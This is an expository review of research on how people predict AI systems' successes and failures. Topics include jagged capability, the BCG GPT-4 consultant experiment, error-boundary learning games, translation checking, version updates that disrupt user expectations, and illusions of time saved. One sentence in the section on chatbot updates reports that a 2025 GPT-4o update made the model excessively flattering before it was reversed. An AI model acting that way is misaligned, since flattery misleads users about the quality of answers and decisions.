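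People's inferences often sounded reasonable but turned out wrong. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answer an economics question about income and saving, participants became more confident that it could work out a string of additions and multiplications with small numbers, but it could not. The model also correctly answered which position one soccer player ended up in after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about her teammate. Vafa and colleagues picked these cases to show how generalization fails, so the cases don't show how often it fails.

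A smaller study compared forecasts about language models with forecasts about people. Participants saw answers to high school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles, and knew that some came from AI systems and some from humans, but not which. Their confidence in their forecasts matched the results better when a human had given the answers. Since participants could not tell the two apart with certainty, they presumably used a similar rule for both, and that rule fitted people better. The study included answers from only 15 people and covered only two tasks.

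### Caution and the cost of mistakes

Vafa and colleagues then asked which language models suit the way people generalize. A model scores higher when people have high confidence in the answers it gets right and low confidence in the ones it gets wrong. Each right answer adds *b*, the person's belief that it would be right, and each wrong answer adds α(1 − *b*), where α is the weight on mistakes. They divide the total by the highest possible total, so the score falls between 0 and 1.

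The weight corresponds to how cautious a user is. If a mistake costs α times as much as a success is worth, delegating pays off only when her belief is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1, the threshold is 50%, and with α = 99, it is 99%. The researchers scored eight models, including these four:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
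| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

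The beliefs behind these scores are BERT's estimates rather than participants' answers. BERT received only the two questions and whether the model had answered the first one correctly, so that result was its only way to distinguish GPT-4 from Alpaca, a much weaker model. GPT-4 got more of the first questions right, which raised the estimated confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who had used GPT-4 for a month would have had far more evidence for judging when it would be right.

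The reversal is also small. At the 99% threshold, correct answers barely affect the score, which is close to how much people doubted the model, on average, on the questions it failed. The scores therefore imply that people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on the questions it got wrong, only one or two percentage points more than they would have given Alpaca. The researchers used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance. A user who delegates only above 99% would probably have answered nearly all of these failed questions herself.

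GPT-4's lead at 50% is about eight times as large as its deficit at 99%, and it still led at 90%. A safer reading is that the better model's mistakes were no easier to foresee after one answer than the weaker model's. All eight models date from 2023. Current models would very probably answer most of these questions correctly, which leaves fewer mistakes to foresee but does not make the remaining ones easier to foresee.

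### Carrying a belief from one task to another

A user normally sees many answers before she moves on to something new. In an experiment on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, Biswas and colleagues tracked each participant's beliefs over 30 trials, for 7,200 trials in all. In every trial, the participant chose whether to answer herself or let the AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one.

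About 3 points in 10 carry over from one task to the next, or more than 4 in a simpler analysis. Part of this carryover could reflect personality rather than experience, because a person who trusts machines will be optimistic about every task. Each additional point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 percentage points higher. But the tasks came in random order, so personality cannot explain why participants also started with higher expectations when the AI had just been more accurate. The AI's accuracy seems to have affected those expectations only through participants' beliefs about it, since it predicted nothing further once the researchers accounted for the beliefs participants stated.

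Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as a departure from rationality, on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. If a single system handles all three tasks, good performance on one is some evidence of general quality, and a newcomer can't know how weak that evidence is. In this experiment it was misleading, because a participant who had just finished the AI's best task could only move on to one it did worse.

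Within a task, participants changed their minds too slowly. Before each task, they had said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. The researchers used these replies to calculate how firmly each person held her starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary past answers, *n*₀. Under Bayes' rule, the *t*-th real answer should then change her belief by

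(outcome − current belief) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a participant whose starting belief of 60% carries the weight of four past answers. If the first answer is wrong, her belief should change by (0 − 0.6)/5, or −12 points, to 48%. Participants moved about half as far as the formula requires, which would leave her at 54%. Careless replies to the hypothetical questions would also make people look slow to learn, so "half" is a rough figure.

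These results may explain why a single answer rarely had any effect in the survey by Vafa and colleagues. If one mistake lowers confidence in the same task by 6 points, and 30% of that carries over to a different task, the change is less than 2 points. Many people would not bother to move a slider by so little. After ten answers, the effect is large enough to notice.

Beliefs also affected what participants did. With self-confidence held constant, 10 points more confidence in the AI was associated with 21% higher odds of letting it answer. Ten points more self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%. The link between belief and delegation was weakest for questions about images, where people already delegated often. Suppose one participant leaves the image task 30 points more confident in the AI than another. She would start the grammar task about 9 points more confident, and her odds of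 delegating the first grammar question would be nearly a fifth higher, even though the AI gets most grammar questions wrong.

Participants in this experiment saw the correct answer after every trial. But the manager will not find out whether the assistant was right about the liability clause unless she asks a lawyer or the clause is tested in a dispute, so a belief she carries over from its work on email could last much longer than theirs.

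### Gaps between reliable tasks

Generalizing from one answer to a similar question works if an AI's performance changes gradually from one task to the next. When performance is jagged, success varies sharply between tasks that look alike to people, so even a careful reasoner will make mistakes. Gans (2026) worked out some of the consequences mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

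In his model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the exact answer at points scattered at random along the line, and it estimates everything in between from the nearest known point on either side. The correct answer follows a random path, so it can change considerably over a short distance. For a task at *x*, between known points at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

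(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap 2 units long, it never exceeds 0.5. In a gap 8 units long, it reaches 2 in the middle and is already 0.875 one unit from either end. A user who sees an accurate answer is probably near a known point, but she can't tell whether the gap next to it is short or long. This is true even if she and the AI agree about which tasks are similar, as Gans assumes, and real users can't count on that agreement.

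Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters long. Longer spans sag more. An engineer who measures each span once finds an average length of 5 meters. But someone walking across spends 80% of her time on the long spans, so the span beneath her averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the pillars are placed at random, the average span beneath the walker is twice the overall average.

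Doubling the number of pillars cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters. Every step is now safer, but she still spends 80% of the walk on the longer spans. Gans argues that a bigger or better-trained model can likewise improve on every benchmark and remain just as uneven relative to its own average.

The paradox depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line, but people ask mostly about common things. Developers' training data also cover common things best, so most of a daily user's tasks may fall on short spans. The assumption of even spread fits better when users try something unusual, so the model probably describes novel tasks better than routine ones.

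Gans also compares users who can see the spans with users who can't. A user who can't see them has to accept or reject the whole bridge. If she tolerates an average of 6 meters, she should refuse to cross the original bridge, even though its short spans are perfectly safe. A user who can see the spans will use the short ones and avoid the rest. Because she knows which cases go wrong, she gets some value from the system however bad it is on average. The first user lacks that knowledge, even if she knows the system's base rate exactly.

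Nobody starts out with such a map. In Gans's model, a user builds one by testing tasks and checking the results, and she learns slowly if tasks differ in many ways or if reliability changes abruptly. A possible shortcut is to describe a system by several underlying abilities and compare these with what a new task requires. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) takes this approach and gives the example of an athlete who can jump two meters and will therefore fail at three.

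Known points and gaps are a metaphor for whatever makes a real system uneven. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) looked for an actual cause in a small neural network trained to predict the next board in a series. Each prediction required certain sums from the current board. The network learned to do this arithmetic reliably on some boards but got it wrong on others, which accounted for part of its failures. A person who saw only the predictions would have had no obvious way to tell the two kinds of board apart.

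### The consultants' experiment

The best-known evidence that people misjudge such boundaries comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). About half worked on a new shoe, from first ideas to a press release. The others had to advise a chief executive on which of their company's brands had the most potential for growth. In each group, some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short course in how to use it.

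On the 18 shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster, and graders scored their work at least 30% higher on average. On the brand problem, 84.5% of consultants without AI gave the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the course. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups may be due to chance, but both did clearly worse than the consultants without AI. The GPT-4 groups' recommendations were still rated more coherent, so readers could not have spotted the wrong ones by the quality of the writing.

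The researchers had designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss their significance. Both sets of tasks resembled the consultants' normal work. The consultants were experts on the problem but had little experience of how GPT-4 performed on it, and they could not tell from their expertise where it would fail.

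However, nobody asked the consultants to forecast whether GPT-4 would succeed, so we can only infer from the results that they trusted it too much. Those with GPT-4 may also have put in less effort. Consultants without AI spent an average of 38 minutes on the brand problem, compared with 31 minutes for those with GPT-4 and 26 for those who had also taken the course. And because the researchers chose one problem they knew GPT-4 would get wrong, the experiment can't show how often consultants would encounter one like it. GPT-4 is long out of date, so where the boundary lay in 2023 is now only of historical interest.

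### The same question, asked again

One correct answer from an AI system does not guarantee another, even when the question is the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI systems still produce inconsistent outputs when given identical or similar inputs.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in 18 recent models. Their test, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, has 544 prompts that are easy for people. One shows a neon sign, and the model has to name the color of the third letter of each word. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers gave each model several tries.

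The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they scored 100% when one success in repeated tries was enough. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models' scores fell far more, and for one of them the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

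Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A user who needs only one answer can predict success every time and be wrong only 3% of the time. She has a problem if she needs a long series of answers without a mistake, or if she takes one correct answer as proof that the system has mastered the task.

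The exam also overstates how often models fail easy questions. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries and a failure would seem absurd to people. They were looking for failures that people wouldn't expect, but they did not ask anyone to predict the results. The scores therefore show that the best current models still fail in surprising ways, but not how often an ordinary user will see such a failure.

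Visual questions accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions. In Gans's model, extra reasoning works like a second, independent estimate of the answer, and it helps most in the widest gaps. If the second estimate has an expected squared error of 0.5, combining it with the first reduces the error from 2 to 0.4 where the first estimate is poor, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 where it is better, so performance becomes more even. Extra reasoning can't have this effect if the system has misread the picture, because every later step starts from the same mistake.

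*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found an even sharper contrast in July, using 85 visual problems such as counting faces or connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Someone who had watched Claude Fable 5 write difficult programs, and who judged it by a single scale of ability, would have expected it to count shapes almost perfectly. Seeing it count a few shapes would have led them to a more accurate prediction, at least for counting.

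## What repeated use teaches

After a year of email, the purchasing manager may know when her assistant fails as well as how often. If she has noticed that its mistakes all come in messages about meetings across time zones, she has found its error boundary, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe the boundary as a function that returns "true" for inputs the system handles correctly and "false" for all others. A user's mental model is her own version of this function. It may rest on different information, since the manager might know that a colleague is in Tokyo this week even if the message doesn't mention it.

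### Learning where Marvin fails

Bansal and colleagues used a game set on an assembly line to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Workers recruited online had to decide whether each passing object was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could accept it or press a button to compute the correct one. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. The rule for what counted as a defect was random, so workers could not learn to spot defects themselves and could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

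In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. If the objects come in two sizes and two shapes, with each combination equally common, Marvin is right 75% of the time. A worker who knows only this rate should never accept a recommendation, so she earns nothing. If she knows about the small circles, she can accept Marvin's recommendations on all other objects and average 3 cents a round.

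One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to override those too, she made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then seems to have realized that color didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Workers earned more when a single combination of two features, such as red squares, described all of Marvin's errors than when there were two such combinations. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible rules to consider.

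Consistency mattered even more. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but still never failed on the others. The share of workers making the best choice rose to 100% over time. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the rest, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

Workers in that last version also had little to gain from learning the boundary instead of pressing the button every time. Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, just above the 80% break-even point, so accepting those recommendations earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4. The result therefore includes both workers who couldn't find the boundary and workers who may have decided it wasn't worth using.

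Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That would also have removed workers who tried but learned nothing, so the remaining scores probably overstate how well people learn. The game was also far easier than predicting a modern assistant. Each object had only a handful of visible features, while emails can differ in countless ways. The manager's time-zone rule is about as favorable a case for learning as real life offers, because the assistant fails on half of the emails the rule covers and on no others.

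### Listening for bad translations

Han and colleagues studied a more realistic system, which translated spoken French into written English. Their 45 participants heard 16 short French passages, sentence by sentence, and saw the machine's translation of each sentence. They could replace any sentence with a professional translation. A second AI system then answered a question using only the English text. It always answered correctly from a fully professional translation, so any wrong answer came from a translation error the participant had left in.

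The researchers used the scoring to measure what participants knew about the translator's errors. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence replaced, so replacing one sentence in a four-sentence passage left 9 points and replacing all four left none. A wrong answer lost 6 points. Suppose a participant thinks the machine's version is good enough with probability *p*. Leaving it alone earns 12*p* − 6(1 − *p*) points on average, or 18*p* − 6. If she knows which sentence is doubtful, replacing it earns 9 for certain, so she should leave the passage alone only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Participants therefore had to predict both whether the translation would fail and in which sentence.

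For each question, Han and colleagues tracked simple regret, the gap between the points a participant earned and the most she could have earned. Average regret fell from question to question, while points and correct answers rose. People with intermediate French improved fastest. Fluent speakers improved more slowly, perhaps because they did well from the start. Regret grew among people with only basic French, who tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty.

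The participants who improved were probably learning how the translator fails, not just how to play the game, because the people with basic French had the same time to learn the rules and got no better. A participant who lost 6 points knew that some sentence was wrong, but not which one. French speakers probably improved because they could find it by comparing the audio with the English, while people with little French had only the English to go on.

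People mostly learned surface cues. They improved fastest at handling incomplete or unnatural translations and at catching errors caused by noise or by words that sound alike. They hardly improved on rare words and names, although most already handled those fairly well. They did worst with errors related to the topic. Of the 16 passages, 11 contained a serious error, and most of those were about sports, while the five good ones were mostly about science. Participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other. Distrusting the sports passages was a rule as simple as any of Marvin's and would have caught most of the bad translations, but people don't seem to have learned it.

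Even with practice, participants were far from knowing the boundary between translations they could accept and those they should replace. Accepting every translation would have scored −6 in total, and replacing every sentence would have scored 0. If every passage had four sentences and at most one that needed replacing, a perfect player would have scored 159. Participants averaged 45, even though two-thirds of them had either a transcript of the French or highlighting on likely errors. People with highlighting got the most correct answers (70%, against 65% with no help) but the fewest points (39 on average, against 47), because they often replaced whatever was highlighted. With 15 people in each group, these differences are uncertain, but they fit the idea that warnings can improve people's decisions without teaching them to predict the next error.

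### Feedback outside the laboratory

Players in both experiments quickly learned the results of their choices, and they always dealt with the same system. An office worker can't count on either condition. A manager will probably hear the same day if the assistant gets a meeting time wrong, but she may never find out that it left a useful discount out of a summary. Seeing the outputs alone may not be enough, and in some experiments it did not help people predict new ones.

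Real chat records suggest that many users stop experimenting early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. It separated what each person asked for from how they phrased it. Phrasing settled within three to five conversations, and wording that people used early was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. Users settled on different habits instead of converging on one that worked best.

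Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a chatbot gives a plausible reply to almost any request. When a clumsy prompt produces an acceptable answer, the user sees no sign that a better one was available. Their data can't test this explanation, and a person with fixed habits might still be learning which answers to trust. But someone who always asks the same way will at best learn how the system responds to that way of asking.

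Users may switch between mental models of a system instead of refining one. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users of language models, found that participants alternated between contradictory ideas of what the system was. One researcher could justify using it in her methodology by thinking of it as a calculator, while treating it as an independent collaborator would have broken academic norms. People like her choose an idea of the system partly because it makes them comfortable continuing to use it. There is no particular reason for that idea to become more accurate with practice. However, a user with two contradictory views of the system could still know that it gets time zones wrong.

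### How a better system can undo what users know

Developers often replace a system just as people have learned its weaknesses. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 emails for the manager and makes mistakes in five of the ten that involve time zones, but in none of the others. She checks those ten, corrects the five mistakes and sends the other 90 unread. The developer then releases a version that handles time zones perfectly but makes mistakes in three of the other 90 emails.

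| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct drafts | 95 | 97 |
| Time-zone emails she checks | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes she catches | 5 | 0 |
| Mistakes she sends | 0 | 3 |

The assistant is better, but the manager and the assistant together do worse until she changes what she checks. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that a more accurate AI system lowered the combined performance of the person and the system when its new errors fell in cases that people had learned to trust. The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, the new version keeps 92 of the old version's 95 correct drafts, so its compatibility is 97%. Even a small loss of compatibility can be harmful if it falls entirely on work that nobody checks. The researchers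 recommend training new versions with an extra penalty for mistakes the old version didn't make.

New mistakes of this kind are common in language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small models that anyone can download. Average accuracy rose in every pair, and by 4 to 20 percentage points between closely matched generations. But on one set of programming problems, after each of these updates, the new version failed at least 8% of the problems the old version had solved. In one math problem, a woman teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who each pay $15. The older model correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Its successor answered $2,925, which would be right if she taught five classes in total from Monday to Friday.

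Sheng and Lu found that on multiple-choice questions, the new errors after an update were concentrated among questions on which the old version had low confidence. On the same programming problems, the old version's confidence predicted which solutions would break little better than chance. Comparing the two versions' internal probabilities sometimes helped, but no measure worked best for every task and update, and ordinary users have none of these measures. The tested models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, so current leading systems may lose fewer correct answers when their developers update them.

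Users can correct mistaken expectations of an AI. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes evidence that the joint performance of people and AI drops after an update, then returns to its earlier level as people revise their mental models. It argues that recovery takes longer if nobody explains what changed, and that some users will defer to the new version because they assume the latest is the best.

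### Updates to deployed chatbots

Sometimes users notice an update at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then reversed it within days. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists this among several updates that disturbed people's relationships with chatbots. Another was Character.AI's introduction of a new model, after which users complained that familiar characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. Zhu and colleagues note that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users also reported that their usual ways of prompting worked less well.

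Other changes are much easier to miss. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked five chatbots for 30 days in September and October 2026, asking each the same questions twice a day. Halfway through, the French company Mistral moved its chatbot to a new system, which users would have seen mainly as a renamed option. The chatbot's comments became three to four times longer, its scores milder and its stated confidence lower. For five of the eight quantities measured, the values on every day after the switch fell outside the range of values from before it.

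A regular Mistral user who expected the old verdicts would have been wrong about the new ones. Someone more familiar with Mistral's competitors might have done better, since the average distance between its scores for presidential actions and those of the other four chatbots fell from 0.85 to 0.51. The new system's answers also varied less between the two daily runs, so it was probably easier to learn once a user realized it had changed.

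A chatbot's behavior may change even when its name and version stay the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional beliefs, found marked differences between tests in mid-August and early October, although the models and interface were nominally the same. Developers can also change which model answers, as OpenAI did when it began sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

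Some users explore again when they get a new model. Zhu and colleagues identified 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available on the site that collected their conversations. The wording of their last requests to GPT-3.5 was very similar, but their first requests to GPT-4 were about as varied as a newcomer's. These people had chosen the new model from a separate page, so they knew they had something to learn, while Mistral's users had much less reason to experiment.

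These chatbot studies examined either the chatbots' behavior or users' reactions to it. None had the same people predict a chatbot's answers before and after an update, which would show how much of their knowledge still applied.

### Expecting AI to save time

People who know a task well can still mispredict how AI will affect it. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reports a study of 24 short tasks, such as explaining how to boil an egg or finding a spelling mistake. 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and another 836 were timed doing them, some alone and some with GPT-4o. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted.

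People expected AI to save them more than two minutes on one logic problem, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer than those who worked alone, apparently because GPT-4o's explanations were long and hard to follow. Across all the tasks, the model took only about three seconds to reply. Users spent most of the time writing the request and reading the answer, which people seem to have left out of their forecasts.

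*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reports a larger set of experiments with 2,691 people. These experiments also measured mental effort, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Effort without AI | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

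People expected AI to save 56 seconds, but it saved only 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. They also overestimated how much effort it would save, but for a different reason: they correctly judged the effort of using AI but exaggerated the effort of working without it. On the easier version of each task, AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

These are forecasts of AI's benefit, not of its outputs. A participant could be certain that GPT-4o would add 27 and 56 correctly and still misjudge how long it would take to type the question and read the reply. The tasks also take less than five minutes, so the results provide little evidence about work where AI could save hours.

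More experience with AI didn't make the forecasts better. In the study of 1,237 people, how often participants used AI did not predict the size of their error. A study by He and colleagues also found no benefit from general experience when people predicted GPT-4o's choices, and researchers have found none among pilots.

In the last of the larger set of experiments, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it on two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They also agreed less that the easy tasks were faster to do without AI, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Habit may explain some of the repeated use, and two tasks in one session can't show what months of practice would do. The timer was hidden, and nobody who used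 AI on a task found out how long it would have taken them alone, so they got no feedback on how much time AI saved.

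## What happens when the cases change

Sometimes the cases change while the system stays the same. Suppose a real estate agent has used a pricing model on hundreds of ordinary apartments, and a client brings her a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. To use the model well, she has to notice that the apartment is unusual, predict the model's price, and decide whether to follow it. She may be good at one of these and bad at the others. She may spot the odd layout but wrongly assume that the model accounts for it, or she may predict the model's price exactly but not see that it makes no sense. She may also ignore the model's price because she knows the neighborhood, without having thought about the model at all.

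Experiments that compare ordinary and unusual cases rarely measure all three abilities. Most of them measure only whether people follow the model.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, put people in almost the agent's position. Their model estimated apartment sale prices on New York's Upper West Side as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. This formula explained 82% of the variation in prices but left out the number of bedrooms. It gave a price of $816,000 for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bathroom and $1,516,000 for one the same size with three.

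Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the prices it produced. A second version of the model used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, and again only some participants saw how it worked. The two versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the researchers presented the model.

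The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practiced on ten apartments, seeing the model's price and the real one each time. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they predicted the model's price, saw it, and estimated what the apartment had sold for. The first ten were ordinary. The 11th had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the 12th, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. No one-bedroom apartment in the practice set had a second bathroom, so participants had not yet seen the model price a layout like these.

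People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices for the ordinary apartments. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give no matching scores for the unusual apartments, but they describe the errors. People who had not seen a formula predicted lower prices than the model gave, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout. This looks like human projection, and is some of the most direct evidence that people who can predict a model's outputs on ordinary cases go wrong on unusual ones.

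The practice apartments would also have encouraged this mistake. Only the two largest had a second bathroom, so participants had little chance to learn that the model priced bathrooms separately from size. A participant could have ignored bathrooms and drawn a straight line between the model's prices for the smallest and largest practice apartments. Her predictions would have been within about $205,000 of the two-feature model's price on all ten ordinary test apartments, but about $655,000 too low on the three-bathroom apartment. Nobody checked whether participants used such a rule, but it would fail for the same reason as using retweets to predict a feed sorted by likes.

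### Knowing the formula and missing the mistake

People who saw how the model worked were no better at correcting it. On ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated sale prices more accurately than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model. The two-bathroom apartment had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. On that apartment, people without a model were the most accurate, followed by people with a model and then the model itself.

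On the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, people who had seen a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who had not. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical U.S. levels. The apartment was invented and has no real sale price, so the claim that the model overpriced it rests on the common-sense view that few people would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

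The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen had kept people from noticing the layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model as well as anyone else. In a fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the message moved further from the model's price than those who didn't, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

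So the formula could help people predict the model while making them less likely to notice that a case was strange. The warning helped them notice strange cases and correct for them, but participants in the fourth experiment didn't predict the price the model would give, so the experiment can't show whether the warning also improved prediction.

In the first three experiments, people always saw the unusual apartments last, so that an obvious mistake by the model couldn't lower their trust in it on the ordinary ones. Tiredness could therefore explain part of the difference between ordinary and unusual apartments, though not the differences between groups. The evidence also comes from one model and very few unusual apartments.

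### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) used hundreds of cases and left a whole group out of each model's training data. Each participant predicted either whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or which of five professions a person had, based on a short online biography. The models were simple classifiers that added up weighted features or words.

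For pretrial release, the researchers trained the model only on defendants aged 25 or over and used younger defendants as the out-of-distribution cases. For reoffending, the cutoff was 26. For professions, they trained on biographies of at least 281 characters and used shorter ones as the out-of-distribution cases. They compared several splits and chose the ones that lowered the models' accuracy most, so the drops don't show how much accuracy a model would usually lose when its cases change.

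Each task had 1,296 participants, divided equally among six groups. One group worked without any AI. The others first studied five or six examples with the model's answers and an explanation, which was either a fixed set of highlights or an interactive display. The interactive display let them change details such as a defendant's age and see whether the model's answer changed. Everyone then judged ten ordinary and ten out-of-distribution cases. Three of the groups saw the model's answers while judging.

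The table shows how accurately the group without AI and the model performed on the same cases. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time for defendants and 20% for professions.

| Task | People alone, ordinary cases | Model, ordinary cases | People alone, out-of-distribution cases | Model, out-of-distribution cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
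| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On ordinary cases, all six groups were less accurate than the model in all three tasks. The gap between people and the model was smaller on out-of-distribution cases in almost every group. On these cases, the groups were still clearly less accurate than the model in the profession task, but they roughly matched it in the defendant tasks. A few groups did slightly better than the model in the defendant tasks, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

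Liu and colleagues had expected people to do better relative to the model on these cases because they would spot its mistakes. But the gap can also shrink because the model's accuracy falls more than people's, as happened in the group without AI. On pretrial release, this group went from 7.5 points behind the model to 0.9 points ahead, even though their own accuracy fell by 5 points, because the model's fell by 13.4. They never saw the model's answers, so they can't have caught its mistakes.

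Seeing the model's answers made no measurable difference to people's accuracy on the defendant tasks, with either kind of case. On pretrial release, the group that did best relative to the model had practiced with the interactive display and then worked without the model's answers. The answers did help people on the profession task, where the model was much better than they were. Interactive explanations didn't make people more accurate than fixed ones on any task, though people judging defendants found them more useful.

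### Agreeing with a model without seeing it

Liu and colleagues also counted how often people gave the same answer as the model. On pretrial release, every group agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on younger defendants. Every group also agreed with it less often when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people seemed to recognize where the model was more likely to be wrong.

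That reading gives people too much credit. "Every group" includes the people who had no AI, and they could not have recognized anything about a model they had never used. They judged young defendants differently from the model. The groups that saw the answers may also have become suspicious, but the other results give little sign of it. In the reoffending task, all three groups that worked without the answers agreed with the model less often on younger defendants, while two of the three groups that saw the answers showed no reliable drop. In all three tasks, people who saw the model's answers on out-of-distribution cases were generally more likely to make the same mistakes as the model than people who didn't.

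In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies than on long ones, even though the model was less accurate on the short ones. Liu and colleagues think that people felt less sure of themselves with so little text and deferred to the model. That may be part of the reason, but people working alone were also more accurate on the short biographies, so some of the extra agreement could be cases where the person and the model were both right.

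A pilot study with 15 university participants, who thought aloud as they worked, gives a better idea of why people reject a model's answer. Participants often did so when the model's explanation contradicted their intuition about the case. One overruled the model because they thought a drug offense was too minor to suggest that a defendant would violate the terms of release. The participant could have held that opinion about defendants without any expectation of how the model would perform.

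### Why reliance is weak evidence of prediction

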